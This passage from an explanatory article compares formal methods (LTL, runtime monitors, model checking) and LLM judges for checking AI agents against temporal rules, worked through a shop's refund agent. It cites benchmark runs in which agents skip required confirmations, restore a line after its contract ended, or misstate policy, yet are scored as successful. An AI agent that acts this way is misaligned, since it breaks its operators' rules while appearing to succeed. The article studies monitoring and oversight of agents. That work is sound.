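# Checking AI agents against temporal rules: formal methods, learned checkers and their combination

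## Temporal rules for AI agents and the two ways to check them

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a customer database, a payment system or a file system. Each tool call is a request with a name and arguments, for instance `refund` with an order number and an amount. The tool acts or returns data, and the model reads the result, then makes another call or writes to the user. The trace is the ordered record of the calls, results and messages in one session.

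Organisations that deploy agents usually give them rules, many of which concern order or timing. A common example, from the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), is that authentication must precede data access. There are two broad ways to check such a temporal rule. The formal way is to translate the rule into a logic with an exact meaning and have an algorithm compute the verdict. The learned way is to leave the rule in plain language and have a trained model, usually a second language model, judge whether the agent's trace follows it. Which is better depends on what the rule is about, how much work it takes to write the rule precisely, and how certain the verdict needs to be.

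### Right result, wrong procedure

Agent benchmarks mostly measure results. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, checks the database at the end of each conversation. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the agent solves a task if the database ends in the same state that a reference sequence of tool calls would have produced. The benchmark also supports checks on actions and communication, but in most tasks these do not affect the main score.

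*PROBE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, gives a simple example of an error that such scoring misses. A user asks for the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo next Friday. The agent finds a valid economy itinerary, summarises it and books it at once, although the policy requires the user to confirm the itinerary, fare and price first. The booking may be the right one, and the only fault is its timing.

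Recorded runs contain similar faults. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a telecom run in which the agent reads that the contract for a phone line has ended, restores the line anyway, and is scored as successful. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline session in which the agent correctly cancels two duplicate bookings and earns full marks. However, four times it writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid, and it never re-reads the bookings to confirm the cancellations. These faults are much milder than the telecom one, and the re-reading step came from a plan generated by the evaluation tool, not from the airline's policy. A count of "hidden violations" can therefore mix serious breaches with trivial ones.

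*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.29%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.81%) also passed every check on the process. Dantas and colleagues call this second kind of figure, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and within the rules, the safe success rate. The remaining 466 runs with the right outcome failed at least one process check. Fixed rules about event order, tool permissions and matching confirmations caught 137 of them, most of which a language model acting as judge also rejected. Only the judge rejected the other 329. Even without the judge's verdicts, 137 of the 582 runs with the right outcome, or about 24%, had a faulty process.

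*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) estimates that 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench itself conceal a violation. This range depends on the judgement of GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents tested.

### The refund agent and its rules

A small example makes it easier to compare the two approaches. An online shop has an agent that handles refund requests, and the shop gives it four rules:

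- R1: the agent reads no order before it has verified the customer.
- R2: the agent issues no refund before it has an approval.
- R3: the agent eventually confirms every refund to the customer.
- R4: when the agent refuses a refund, it explains the refusal courteously and without misleading the customer.

One session produces the trace T, with one event per step: `verify`, `read_order`, `refund`, `approve`, `end`. The agent verifies the customer and reads the order, as R1 requires. It then issues the refund at step 3 and obtains the approval at step 4, which is too late for R2. The session ends at step 5 without a confirmation, so the agent also breaks R3. T contains no refusal, so R4 does not apply.

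If the agent swapped steps 3 and 4, it would obey R2. Both sessions would leave the same database, with one approval and one refund, unless the database keeps timestamps. A check that uses only the final state must give both sessions the same verdict, and for R2 that verdict is wrong for one of them. Huang proves more generally that a checker can decide a property exactly only if any two runs it cannot distinguish either both satisfy the property or both violate it. A better database comparison therefore cannot fix this problem with outcome scoring.

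### Writing R1, R2 and R3 in temporal logic

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) adapted a logic of tenses to reasoning about computer programs. The paper concentrates on invariances, which hold throughout a run, and eventualities, which require that whenever one situation arises, another follows at some point. For example, an operating system must eventually grant every request it receives. R3 is an eventuality of this form.

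Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of that work. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single step, such as "the agent issues a refund at this step". They combine these propositions using the ordinary logical connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), along with a few temporal operators that relate one step to others.

| Formula | In words | When it holds at a given step of a finite trace |
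| --- | --- | --- |
| `X p` | next p | there is a next step, and p holds there |
| `F p` | eventually p | p holds at this step or at some later one |
| `G p` | always p | p holds at this step and at every later one |
| `p U q` | p until q | q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that |
| `p W q` | p weak until q | `p U q` holds, or p holds all the way to the end |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The first three rules of the shop become:

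- R1: `¬read_order W verify`
- R2: `¬refund W approve`
- R3: `G(refund → F confirm)`

R1 and R2 use weak until because plain until also requires its right-hand side to become true eventually. If a customer only asks about delivery times, and the agent neither verifies anyone nor opens an order, the session should not count as a breach of R1. But `¬read_order U verify` is false of this session because `verify` never happens. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use plain until for a rule of the same form, that a C++ program must start no thread before it has finished initialising. The extra requirement does no harm there, since initialisation ought to happen in every run.

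Writing the rule as a formula also settles questions that the English sentence left open. `¬refund W approve` imposes nothing after the first approval, so a second refund on a different order would pass. It also allows a refund and an approval in the same step, which cannot happen when each step holds one event but could when an agent sends several calls at once. The shop may or may not want either reading.

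R2 also covers an agent that skips the approval, since T without step 4 still violates R2 at step 3. This is probably the more important case in practice. When *MANTRA* (2026) tested agents against the procedures in written manuals, 76% of the failed checks involved a required tool call that the agent never made, and 2% involved the right calls made in the wrong order.

### Sessions that end

The standard semantics of LTL uses infinite traces because Pnueli had in mind programs such as operating systems, which ideally never halt. A refund session does end, so its trace is finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite traces, as the table above does. This changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, `G F p` means that p keeps recurring forever on an infinite trace,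 but only that p holds at the last step on a finite one. The pattern of R3 still requires every refund to have a confirmation at the same step or later, before the trace ends. Dantas and colleagues also use finite traces for agents' plans.

A true-or-false answer would be misleading while a session is still running. After step 2 of T, for example, the agent has not broken R2 but still might. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A rule is satisfied (true) if it holds on every possible continuation of the steps so far, violated (false) if it holds on none, and still open (inconclusive) otherwise. The verdicts for T are as follows.

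| Step | Event | R1 | R2 | R3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `verify` | satisfied | open | open |
| 2 | `read_order` | satisfied | open | open |
| 3 | `refund` | satisfied | violated | open |
| 4 | `approve` | satisfied | violated | open |
| 5 | `end` | satisfied | violated | violated |

R2 is a safety rule, which means that any violation can be identified at a specific step and nothing the agent does later can repair it. R3 is a response rule. After step 3, the agent must send the customer a confirmation, but it can do so at any point before the session ends, so a violation can be confirmed only when the session ends.

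### Why R4 resists

It is easy to write a formula that looks like R4, such as `G(refuse → (courteous ∧ ¬misleading))`. Its temporal part is trivial, and all the difficulty is in deciding whether a given message is `courteous` and whether it is `misleading`.

Every formal check depends on a labelling function, which determines which atomic propositions hold at each step. For `refund`, the function can compare strings, since the tool call carries that name. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), which applies LTL to language-model agents, discusses a harder rule, that an agent must warmly greet the customer before any further conversation. String comparison cannot recognise warmth, so in practice another trained model has to interpret the text.

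"Misleading" is harder to check than "courteous" because it depends on facts outside the message. Whether "our policy does not allow refunds on sale items" misleads the customer depends on the policy and perhaps on the order. Cao and colleagues have a language-model judge assess separately whether the agent's statements match the policy and whether they match the data that the tools returned. In their runs, all three agents had perfect scores for tone, but false statements about policy or data made up most of the violations by one of them, Mistral-Large-3. At least as judged by GPT-5, current agents are more reliably polite than accurate. Yu and colleagues' benchmark also uses a judge for misleading promises, but it checks temporal ordering with fixed rules.

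### Model checking, runtime monitoring and learned checking

Model checking, which dates from the early 1980s, tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), their Turing Award lecture, defines the problem as deciding whether a formula holds at a given starting state in a finite graph of states. An algorithm searches the graph exhaustively, and if the formula does not hold, most model checkers return a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule. For the refund agent, each state might record whether the agent has verified the customer and whether it has an approval, and each edge would be a call that the agent can make. If some edge labelled `refund` leaves a state without approval, the model checker would find a path such as `verify`, `read_order`, `refund` before the agent had served any customers. A language model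 does not come with such a graph, so somebody has to build one, and the proof applies to that graph rather than to the language model itself.

Runtime monitoring does not require a model. A monitor is a program, usually generated automatically from the formula, that follows a single trace and gives one of the three verdicts after each step. Bauer and colleagues describe model checking as testing whether all the runs of a system are permitted, and monitoring as testing whether one run is, which is far easier to compute for most logics. A monitor can treat the agent as a black box, and it can work live or on stored logs. On T it would report the violation of R2 at step 3, but it could not check sessions that have not taken place.

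In learned checking, a trained model receives the trace and judges whether the agent complied, so no formula is needed. The model is usually an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the rule and the trace in plain language, but it can also be a smaller classifier trained for the purpose. The same judge can check R4 as readily as R1. Sharma and colleagues also use a language model to write the rules. It extracts them from the agent's instructions (in the airline example, 68 about the agent's output and 36 about its workflow), and further calls to a language model score the trace against them. Nothing in the way a judge works ensures that its verdict is correct, so its error rate can only be measured by testing it on traces where the answer is known.

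### What each verdict is worth

A successful model check is a proof about a model of the agent. It covers every run of that model, including runs nobody has observed, which no amount of testing can do. How well the proof applies to the real agent depends on whether the model includes everything the agent can do. If the shop's engineers forget to model a second tool that lets the agent issue store credit, the proof of R2 is still valid for the model, but the shop can still lose money.

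A monitor gives a sound verdict on one observed trace, meaning that a definite verdict is never wrong if the stated assumptions hold. Alamdari and colleagues prove this for their monitor, assuming a perfect labelling function, one that assigns every relevant proposition and never a false one. Under this assumption, if the monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the session can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can break it. For R1 and R2, the assumption only requires that the log is complete and that the tool names mean what they appear to mean.

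A learned checker comes with a measured error rate. The judge in CXBench agreed with a human expert on 88.33% of 120 traces. The precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report imply that it missed 10 of the 93 traces the expert found non-compliant and raised a false alarm on 4 of the 27 compliant ones. The researchers had used the same 120 traces to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new traces may well be lower. An error rate also describes a batch of traces, so it doesn't guarantee that the verdict on any particular trace is correct, and it can change when the agent, the rules or the customers change.

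These assurances cannot simply be added together. Huang ranks the claims of checking methods from strongest to weakest as exact results, counts on a named test suite, bounds on risk, and mere description, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. At least one of four methods, including the benchmark's own scoring, flagged 407 of 456 telecom traces. The absence of a flag does not show that the other 49 are compliant.

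A single verdict can also mix kinds of assurance. A monitor for R4 would apply the formula without error, but a trained model would supply the labels `courteous` and `misleading`, so the verdict would have a measured error rate, like that of any other learned checker.

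## Sorting the rules by what each kind of checker can express

The rules in a policy document differ in the evidence needed to show a breach. For some, a single tool call is enough. Others need the whole trace, and a few concern things that no trace records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent policies into four classes: those that depend on the current call alone, those that relate it to earlier data in the trace, those that also limit how long ago something happened, and those that depend on the meaning of free text. All four classes concern a single run, but a policy document may also contain rules about many runs or about what the agent could have done.

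### A procedure for sorting

1. Split compound sentences. "Explain the refusal politely before closing the ticket" contains a rule about order and a rule about tone, and only the second needs a trained model.
2. List the facts that each part mentions, and check whether the log contains them. Ordinary code can read a tool name, an argument or a timestamp. If someone would have to interpret a message, the rule is at least partly about free text.
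3. Decide what evidence would show a breach: one call, one trace, several traces, or knowledge of steps the agent could have taken but didn't.
4. If one trace is enough, check whether the rule has to match identities, measure time or add up amounts, and pick the simplest logic that can do it.
5. Work out whether a breach shows at a definite step or only when the session ends.

The table applies this to the refund agent, with six more rules. The operator `O` ("once") is the past-time counterpart of `F`, so `O p` holds if p holds at this step or an earlier one.

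| Class | Rule | Formula | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of events | R2: no refund before an approval | `¬refund W approve` | one trace |
| Same object across steps | R5: no refund on an order before an approval for that order | `G ∀o (refund(o) → O approve(o))` | one trace with order numbers |
| Deadline | R6: that approval is at most 24 hours old | `G ∀o (refund(o) → O[0,24h] approve(o))` | one trace with timestamps |
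| Counts and sums | R7: refunds in one session total at most $500 | `G (total_refunded ≤ 500)` | one trace with amounts |
| Probability | R8: at most 1% of sessions send a refund to the wrong account | `P≤0.01 [F wrong_account]` | many traces, or a probabilistic model |
| Available options | R9: a human can still stop the agent from every state | `AG EF stop` | a model of the possible steps |
| Comparison between runs | R10: the customer's name does not affect the decision | `∀π ∀π′ (same_case(π,π′) → same_decision(π,π′))` | pairs of traces |
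| Meaning of free text | R4: refusals are courteous and do not mislead | `G (refuse → (courteous ∧ ¬misleading))` | one trace, and a reader |

### Objects, clocks and totals

R1 does not check that the verified customer owns the order. Its formula, `¬read_order W verify`, holds for a session in which the agent verifies Alice and then reads Bob's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for τ-bench that includes the data needed for this check. Before the agent fetches an order, an earlier customer lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer identifier that the lookup returned must match the order's owner. The owner's identity comes from a query to the shop's database, because the trace may not contain it.

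Plain LTL cannot express this for an open-ended set of customers, because its formulas use a fixed, finite list of propositions and a shop does not know next month's order numbers in advance. First-order temporal logic adds variables and quantifiers, so one formula covers every order. However, this requires more memory, since a monitor for R5 has to store which orders have an approval.

Even R5 lets the agent refund the same order twice on one approval. If the shop wants one approval per refund, it can require a new approval between consecutive refunds on an order, which is still a rule about sequence. If approvals may accumulate, so that two approvals permit two later refunds, the checker has to compare the running totals of approvals and refunds.

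For deadlines, Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which attaches a time interval to each temporal operator, as in R6. Their examples include consent that stays valid for 24 hours and a limit on how often an agent may operate a device within six hours. Checking such rules reliably requires accurate timestamps in the log, but the benchmark traces they replayed have none. Counting steps can't replace timestamps, because three tool calls can take a second, or a day if the agent waits for the customer.

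Plain LTL can express small counts. "At most two refunds" is `¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund))`, but a limit of fifty would need the same pattern nested 51 deep. Plain LTL cannot express sums of arbitrary amounts. ContrAgent, the system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), avoids both problems by keeping the arithmetic outside the formula. It updates a counter at each event, compares it with a constant, and passes only the yes-or-no result to the temporal part. R7 is then as simple to monitor as any other "always" rule. ContrAgent's numeric predicates compare a quantity with a fixed bound, so "no more refunds than approvals" would need an extra predicate for the difference.

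### Rules that one trace cannot settle

The formula for R9 belongs to computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the tree of possible futures at each state. `A` means "on every path" and `E` means "on at least one path". So `AG EF stop` requires that, whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to a stop. A system can satisfy this rule even if nobody presses the stop button in any actual session.

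No LTL formula can express R9. Suppose agent M1 can carry on at every step but stops if someone presses a button, while agent M2 has a disconnected button and can only carry on. Every run of M2 is also a possible run of M1, one in which nobody presses the button. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so M2 satisfies every LTL formula that M1 satisfies. But R9 is true of M1 and false of M2. A learned judge that reads only the trace of an uneventful session can't tell the two agents apart either, because both can produce the same trace.

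Dantas and colleagues allow safety properties in LTL, CTL or PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, but define satisfaction on the single finite trace that a plan produces. That definition works for LTL, but a single trace has only one path, so the CTL rule `AG EF stop` reduces to `G F stop`. On a finite trace, `G F stop` is true only if the session ends with a stop, so every refund that completes normally would break the rule.

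R8 is a PCTL formula. Its 1% limit applies to how often wrong refunds happen, while a single trace shows only whether one happened in that session. The shop can compute the probability from a probabilistic model of the agent, or estimate it by monitoring many sessions. If 300 independent sessions contain no wrong refund, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is just under 1%. That estimate holds only for sessions like those 300.

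R10 is a hyperproperty because it compares runs with each other, so a single refusal can't break it. To check it, the shop would have to run the agent on the same case with only the name changed and compare the outcomes. But language models usually sample their output at random, so the outcome may differ even when the name stays the same. A workable version of R10 would therefore compare refusal rates, which also makes it a rule about probabilities.

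### When a breach becomes visible

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness for runs that may continue forever. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong until `¬refund U approve` is the conjunction of the weak until `¬refund W approve`, which is a safety rule, and `F approve`, which is a liveness rule.

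R3 is a liveness rule, because appending a `confirm` to any unfinished trace gives every refund in it a later confirmation. Its verdict therefore stays undecided during the session, so Xiao and colleagues add a check at the end for pending obligations.

A monitor can reach a verdict on some liveness rules but not others. It can report `F confirm` satisfied as soon as the agent confirms something. But it can never reach a verdict on `G F check_inbox`, which requires a permanently running email assistant to check the inbox infinitely often. Any finite trace could be followed by checks that go on forever or by checks that eventually stop, so no finite observation can confirm or refute the rule.

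R3 would also be impossible to check on an endless run, because the agent could always issue one more refund and never confirm it. R3 is checkable only because the session ends. An agent that runs continuously needs a rule with a deadline instead. For example, "Check the inbox at least every ten minutes" is a safety rule, since a breach shows as soon as ten minutes pass without a check. Such a rule is also probably closer to what the operator wanted.

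*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) counts a rule as enforceable during a session if at least one finite trace breaks it permanently. Safety is a stricter condition because it requires every violation to begin with such a trace. The rule "no refund before approval, and every refund confirmed" passes the *AgentLTL* test because a refund before approval breaks it permanently, but a missing confirmation can be detected only when the session ends. Splitting compound rules into their parts before applying the test avoids this problem.

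### Why LTL cannot express "at every second step"

Suppose the shop requires an entry in the audit log at every odd-numbered step and allows any action at the even-numbered ones. A formula that makes logging alternate with other actions is too strict for this rule, because it forbids log entries at even-numbered steps.

The reason is a known limit of LTL on finite traces, which can define only some of the regular languages, the sets of sequences that finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) recognise. It defines the star-free ones, which can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives two examples. The set of sequences that repeat "ab" any number of times is star-free because it can be described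 by excluding sequences that start with b, end with a, or contain "aa" or "bb". The set of sequences that repeat "aa" is regular but not star-free. Recognising it requires checking whether the length is even, and an LTL formula of fixed size can't separate a very long run of identical steps from a run one step longer.

The audit rule fails for the same reason. If one step without a log entry follows a long series of entries, the rule allows that step only if the number of entries in the series is odd.

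The shop can easily get around this limit outside LTL. The labelling function can supply a proposition `odd_step`, or the shop can use linear dynamic logic, the other logic in De Giacomo and Vardi's paper, which adds regular expressions and can express all regular languages. Few business rules have this form anyway, and the most likely one is a sampling rule, such as "every second refund goes to a second reviewer".

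### What the agent rule languages allow

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language whose rules have a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. One rule, triggered before a money transfer, asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. The grammar has negation and conjunction but no temporal operators, and in the formal semantics a condition on an action depends on the current state and the proposed action. On that reading, AgentSpec can express R2 only if the state already contains a fact such as "approved".

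The implementation is more expressive. Conditions are Python functions, and the ones that a language model generates receive the whole trajectory so far. Such a function can search the history for an approval, and another that runs when the agent finishes could look for unconfirmed refunds. AgentSpec can therefore express nearly any rule about one trace. However, the temporal part of the rule is then custom code, which nobody can analyse as a formula. Kekatos and colleagues make the same complaint about rule-based guardrails in general, saying that developers rewrite each policy for each application and that the result is hard to audit or reuse.

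*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system whose policies are written in Datalog, a logical query language for databases. FORGE records events and their dependencies, and decides before each action whether to allow it. A rule like R2 is written `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`, which denies any protected API call that has no approval. Datalog has variables, so R5 is no harder to express than R2.

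It also has recursion, which LTL lacks. FORGE can mark an email as tainted if it depends on an untrusted document or on anything else that is tainted, so taint carries through any number of intermediate messages. A first-order formula without recursion can follow such a chain only up to a length fixed in advance. Recursion also removes the limit on counting, since two rules can label refunds alternately odd and even when the order of events is given.

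FORGE tracks which events may have influenced which, instead of relying on their position in the log. This matters when several agents work at once. In one case study, a drug-safety system, an approval counts only for the agent session that obtained it, so appearing earlier in a shared log is not enough.

As Xiao and colleagues point out, FORGE's policies can only set conditions on the past. They can require that something happened before an action, but not that something follows it. One of FORGE's case studies partly works around this limitation. A coding agent should scan every edit for security problems, and the policy blocks it from pushing code until scans have covered all recent edits, rather than requiring a scan after each one. The shop could handle R3 in the same way, by refusing to let the agent close a ticket with an unconfirmed refund. This works only if there is a later action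 to block, so nothing triggers the check if the customer closes the browser and the session ends.

ContrAgent has the opposite strengths. Its rules are LTLf formulas over a fixed vocabulary of predicates, such as whether the agent calls a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made. LTLf has future operators, so R3 is straightforward to express. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the gain over stateless rules with four short traces. Each call is legitimate on its own, but the traces break rules about order, history, a count and reconfirmation after reading untrusted content. The LTLf monitor catches all four, while a guard that sees one call at a time catches none. This result follows from how the traces were constructed, so it illustrates the difference in expressiveness but doesn't show how often that difference matters.

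A formula in ContrAgent can compare an argument with a stored value, such as the verified customer's identifier. But it can refer to only a fixed number of stored values, so it cannot track approvals for arbitrarily many orders. Each rule also has two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. Logically this is an implication, which LTLf can already express, but separating the two parts lets the report distinguish a fault of the agent from one in its environment, such as a policy service that returned bad data.

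Elkoussy and Perez's language AgentLTL adds quantifiers to LTL on finite traces. To evaluate "for every file the agent opened", the checker collects the files from the trace, substitutes each into the formula and checks the results one by one. The language can also limit how many times an agent calls a tool and how many steps may pass between two calls. It has no built-in support for clock time, and Elkoussy and Perez note that first-order LTL cannot express hyperproperties.

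In AgentLTL's formal semantics, `Called(cite)` is true at every position of a trace if the agent calls `cite` anywhere in it. Read literally, `G(Called(search) → F Called(cite))` therefore accepts an agent that cites first and searches afterwards. Enforcing order requires predicates such as `Before`, which compares the first occurrences of two tools, or custom predicates that receive the position. `Before(approve, refund)` is false if either call is missing, so using it alone for R2 would fail every session without a refund.

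A first-order rule can also check part of a rule that seems to be about meaning. Elkoussy and Perez require every file name, identifier and number in an agent's answer to have appeared in some tool's output. In their tests on code repositories, this rule accepted 20.9% of answers, while an LLM judge given the full trace rated only 6.4% as fully supported. An answer can pass the rule by combining real identifiers into a false claim, and a refusal that mentions no identifiers passes automatically. The rule is therefore best treated as a necessary condition for part of R4 that takes little compute to check.

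### Are learned checkers more expressive?

An LLM judge is more expressive than all of these languages for R4. It is not more expressive for the other rules merely because it accepts any rule that fits into its prompt, since the sentences that a checker accepts do not determine the function that it computes.

A formula and a labelling function together determine exactly which traces pass. When the rule is a sentence in a prompt, which traces pass also depends on the judge's weights, the rest of the prompt and, if the judge samples its answer, chance. The judge will answer even when the evidence is insufficient to decide, as when it is given R9 and the trace of an uneventful session.

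For the temporal part of a rule, a simplified kind of transformer can express exactly what LTL can. Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence in layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position collect information from other positions. Yang and colleagues study a simplified version with hard attention, in which each position reads from exactly one other, and masking, which restricts it to positions on one side. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, provided that no position can read from itself and the input carries no position numbers. LTL defines the same languages, so every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer of this kind, correct on traces of every length, and every such transformer has an equivalent formula.

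A transformer can implement a formula such as R2 in two layers. In the first, each `refund` step checks the earlier steps for an `approve` and records whether there was one. In the second, the last step rejects the trace if any refund lacked an approval. More deeply nested formulas need more layers, and Yang and colleagues prove that adding a layer always allows transformers to recognise more languages.

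The theorem is also an upper limit, so these transformers cannot check "at every second step" either. They can if the input includes a suitable numbering of positions, but they still cannot compute parity, that is, whether a symbol has occurred an odd number of times. Checking "every second refund goes to a second reviewer" requires parity, because any number of other steps may come between refunds. So at least in this idealised setting, a learned checker has no advantage over LTL if it has only the order of the steps, and only a slight one if it also has position numbers.

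Real LLM judges differ from the idealised model in several ways. They use softmax attention, which blends information from many positions. The theorem does not cover this kind of attention. Standard transformers also let a position read from itself. In the hard-attention setting without position numbers, this makes them weaker, because they can no longer distinguish one `approve` from two in a row. But writing out intermediate steps makes transformers much stronger. Yang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that certain transformers with a polynomial number of such steps can decide every problem solvable in polynomial time. A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict could therefore keep a running total for R7 or count refunds, so the theorem should not be read as an upper limit on what current judges can check.

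It also doesn't show that any judge has learned R2. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them from a finite set of examples and may fail. For example, softmax transformers can compute parity in theory, but transformers failed to learn it in experiments from 2020.

The same can happen with much simpler rules. Suppose someone trains a classifier for R2 on traces in which every violation lacks an approval. This is quite likely, since missing calls were far more common than misordered ones in the MANTRA tests. A model that only checks whether `approve` occurs somewhere makes no errors on such data, but it would pass the trace T, where the approval comes one step too late. Test traces from the same source would not reveal the mistake, so a test set for a learned checker needs violations that differ from compliant traces only in the order of their calls.

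In the table below, the model checker's verdict applies to a model of the agent. A "yes" for the LLM judge means only that the trace contains the evidence the judge needs.

| Rule class | AgentSpec (per-call rules) | FORGE (Datalog) | ContrAgent (LTLf) | First-order monitors (AgentLTL, MFOTL) | Model checker | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier event required (R1, R2) | custom code | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
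| Follow-up required (R3) | custom code at the finish | only by blocking a later action | yes, at session end | AgentLTL: yes, at session end | yes | yes |
| Same object (R5) | custom code | yes | fixed number of stored values | yes | for a bounded number of objects | yes |
| Deadline (R6) | custom code | if time is supplied as a fact | clock predicate outside the formal model | MFOTL: yes; AgentLTL: steps only | with a timed model | if the trace has timestamps |
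| Counts and sums (R7) | custom code | small fixed counts; sums need an extension | yes, against a constant | counts; sums need an added function | with bounded totals | yes |
| Probability (R8) | no | no | no | no | with a probabilistic model | not from one trace |
| Available options (R9) | no | no | no | no | yes | not from traces |
| Comparison between runs (R10) | no | no | no | no | by pairing two copies of the model | if it sees both traces |
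| Free text (R4) | custom code that calls a trained model | through an added classifier | text patterns only | text patterns, or an added classifier | no | yes |

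## Writing the specification and counting its cost

The shop can give an LLM judge its policy as written, but a monitor or a model checker needs formulas, which somebody has to write. Dantas and colleagues call writing them the bottleneck of the formal approach. Most of the work is deciding what the policy means and checking whether the formula means the same thing.

### From a policy sentence to a formula

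Suppose the policy reads: "Verify the customer before opening an order. Refunds need a supervisor's approval. Confirm every refund to the customer." R2 comes from the second sentence, which is the shortest of the three and the hardest to formalise.

The first step is to identify the events, a refund and an approval, in the log. The refund is a tool call. The approval is less obvious, since the log may contain the agent's request, the supervisor's answer, and a message telling the customer that a supervisor has agreed. Only the supervisor's answer should count. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates procedural manuals for agents into LTL and makes a similar distinction. It uses one proposition for a call that tries to book a flight and another for a call whose result confirms the booking.

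The author then chooses the propositions. `approve` could mean that a supervisor approves at this step, or `approved` could mean that an approval is currently in force. Either works, but they need different formulas. With `approved`, R2 becomes `G(refund → approved)`, and the labelling function has to remember the approval. If the author confuses the two and writes `G(refund → approve)`, the rule requires an approval in the same step as any refund, which forbids every refund because each step holds only one event.

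The sentence also leaves several questions open. Does one approval cover one refund or the whole session? Must the approval name the order or the amount? If the payment system rejects a refund, can the agent retry under the same approval? Even an expert in logic would have to ask the policy's owner to answer these questions.

Take just the choice between one refund and the whole session. Each reading has a formula:

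- A, one approval per session: `¬refund W approve`
- B, one approval per refund: `(¬refund W approve) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W approve))`

The second half of B requires that after each refund, no further refund happens before a new approval. Short traces show where the two formulas differ. Each of these begins with `verify` and `read_order`:

| Rest of the trace | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `approve`, `refund`, `end` | pass | pass |
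| `refund`, `approve`, `end` | fail | fail |
| `approve`, `refund`, `refund`, `end` | pass | fail |
| `approve`, `refund`, `approve`, `refund`, `end` | pass | pass |
| `approve`, `approve`, `refund`, `refund`, `end` | pass | fail |
| `end` | pass | pass |

The trace T has the refund before the approval, which breaks both A and B, so it can't help choose between them. A session with one approval followed by two refunds separates them. A session with two approvals followed by two refunds is also worth showing to the policy owner. If that session should pass, B is also wrong, and the shop needs a rule that counts approvals and refunds.

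B can also raise a false alarm, because `X` requires a next step to exist. Every complete session finishes with `end`, so this normally does no harm. But if the logging system crashes straight after a legitimate refund, B is false of the truncated trace and the checker reports a violation. LTLf's weak version of "next", which is true at the last step, avoids the problem.

Software can find the separating traces. A method from Krishnamurthi and co-authors has a language model generate several candidate expressions, such as regular expressions. It then uses formal containment between the candidates to produce concrete scenarios on which they disagree, and asks the user about them. This would work well for R2. Every trace that satisfies B also satisfies A. In complete sessions, the two disagree only when the first refund has an approval but a later one has no new approval since the refund before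 it. A shop manager can say whether that is acceptable without seeing a formula.

### How well people write and read formulas

Templates spare the author some of this work. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of recurring specification patterns, such as absence ("this never happens"), precedence and response, each with its formula. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, has similar templates for finite traces. Its "precedence" template corresponds to A and its "alternate precedence" template to B, so an author can choose a template by name instead of writing a nested `W`.

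Within one domain, a few patterns can cover most formulas. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, used eight patterns to cover 674 of the 678 formulas in a set of robot instructions, although they chose the patterns after inspecting the formulas. But engineers who use templates have to learn the template language, its assumptions and the cases it doesn't fit, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) point out in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. Templates also don't help an author who hasn't noticed that a sentence has two readings.

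Without templates, even people who know LTL make many mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL. They then gave the questions that exposed the most misconceptions to two later classes and 29 researchers. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered LTLf. The percentages below are shares of answers, not of people.

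| Group | People | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when explaining one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
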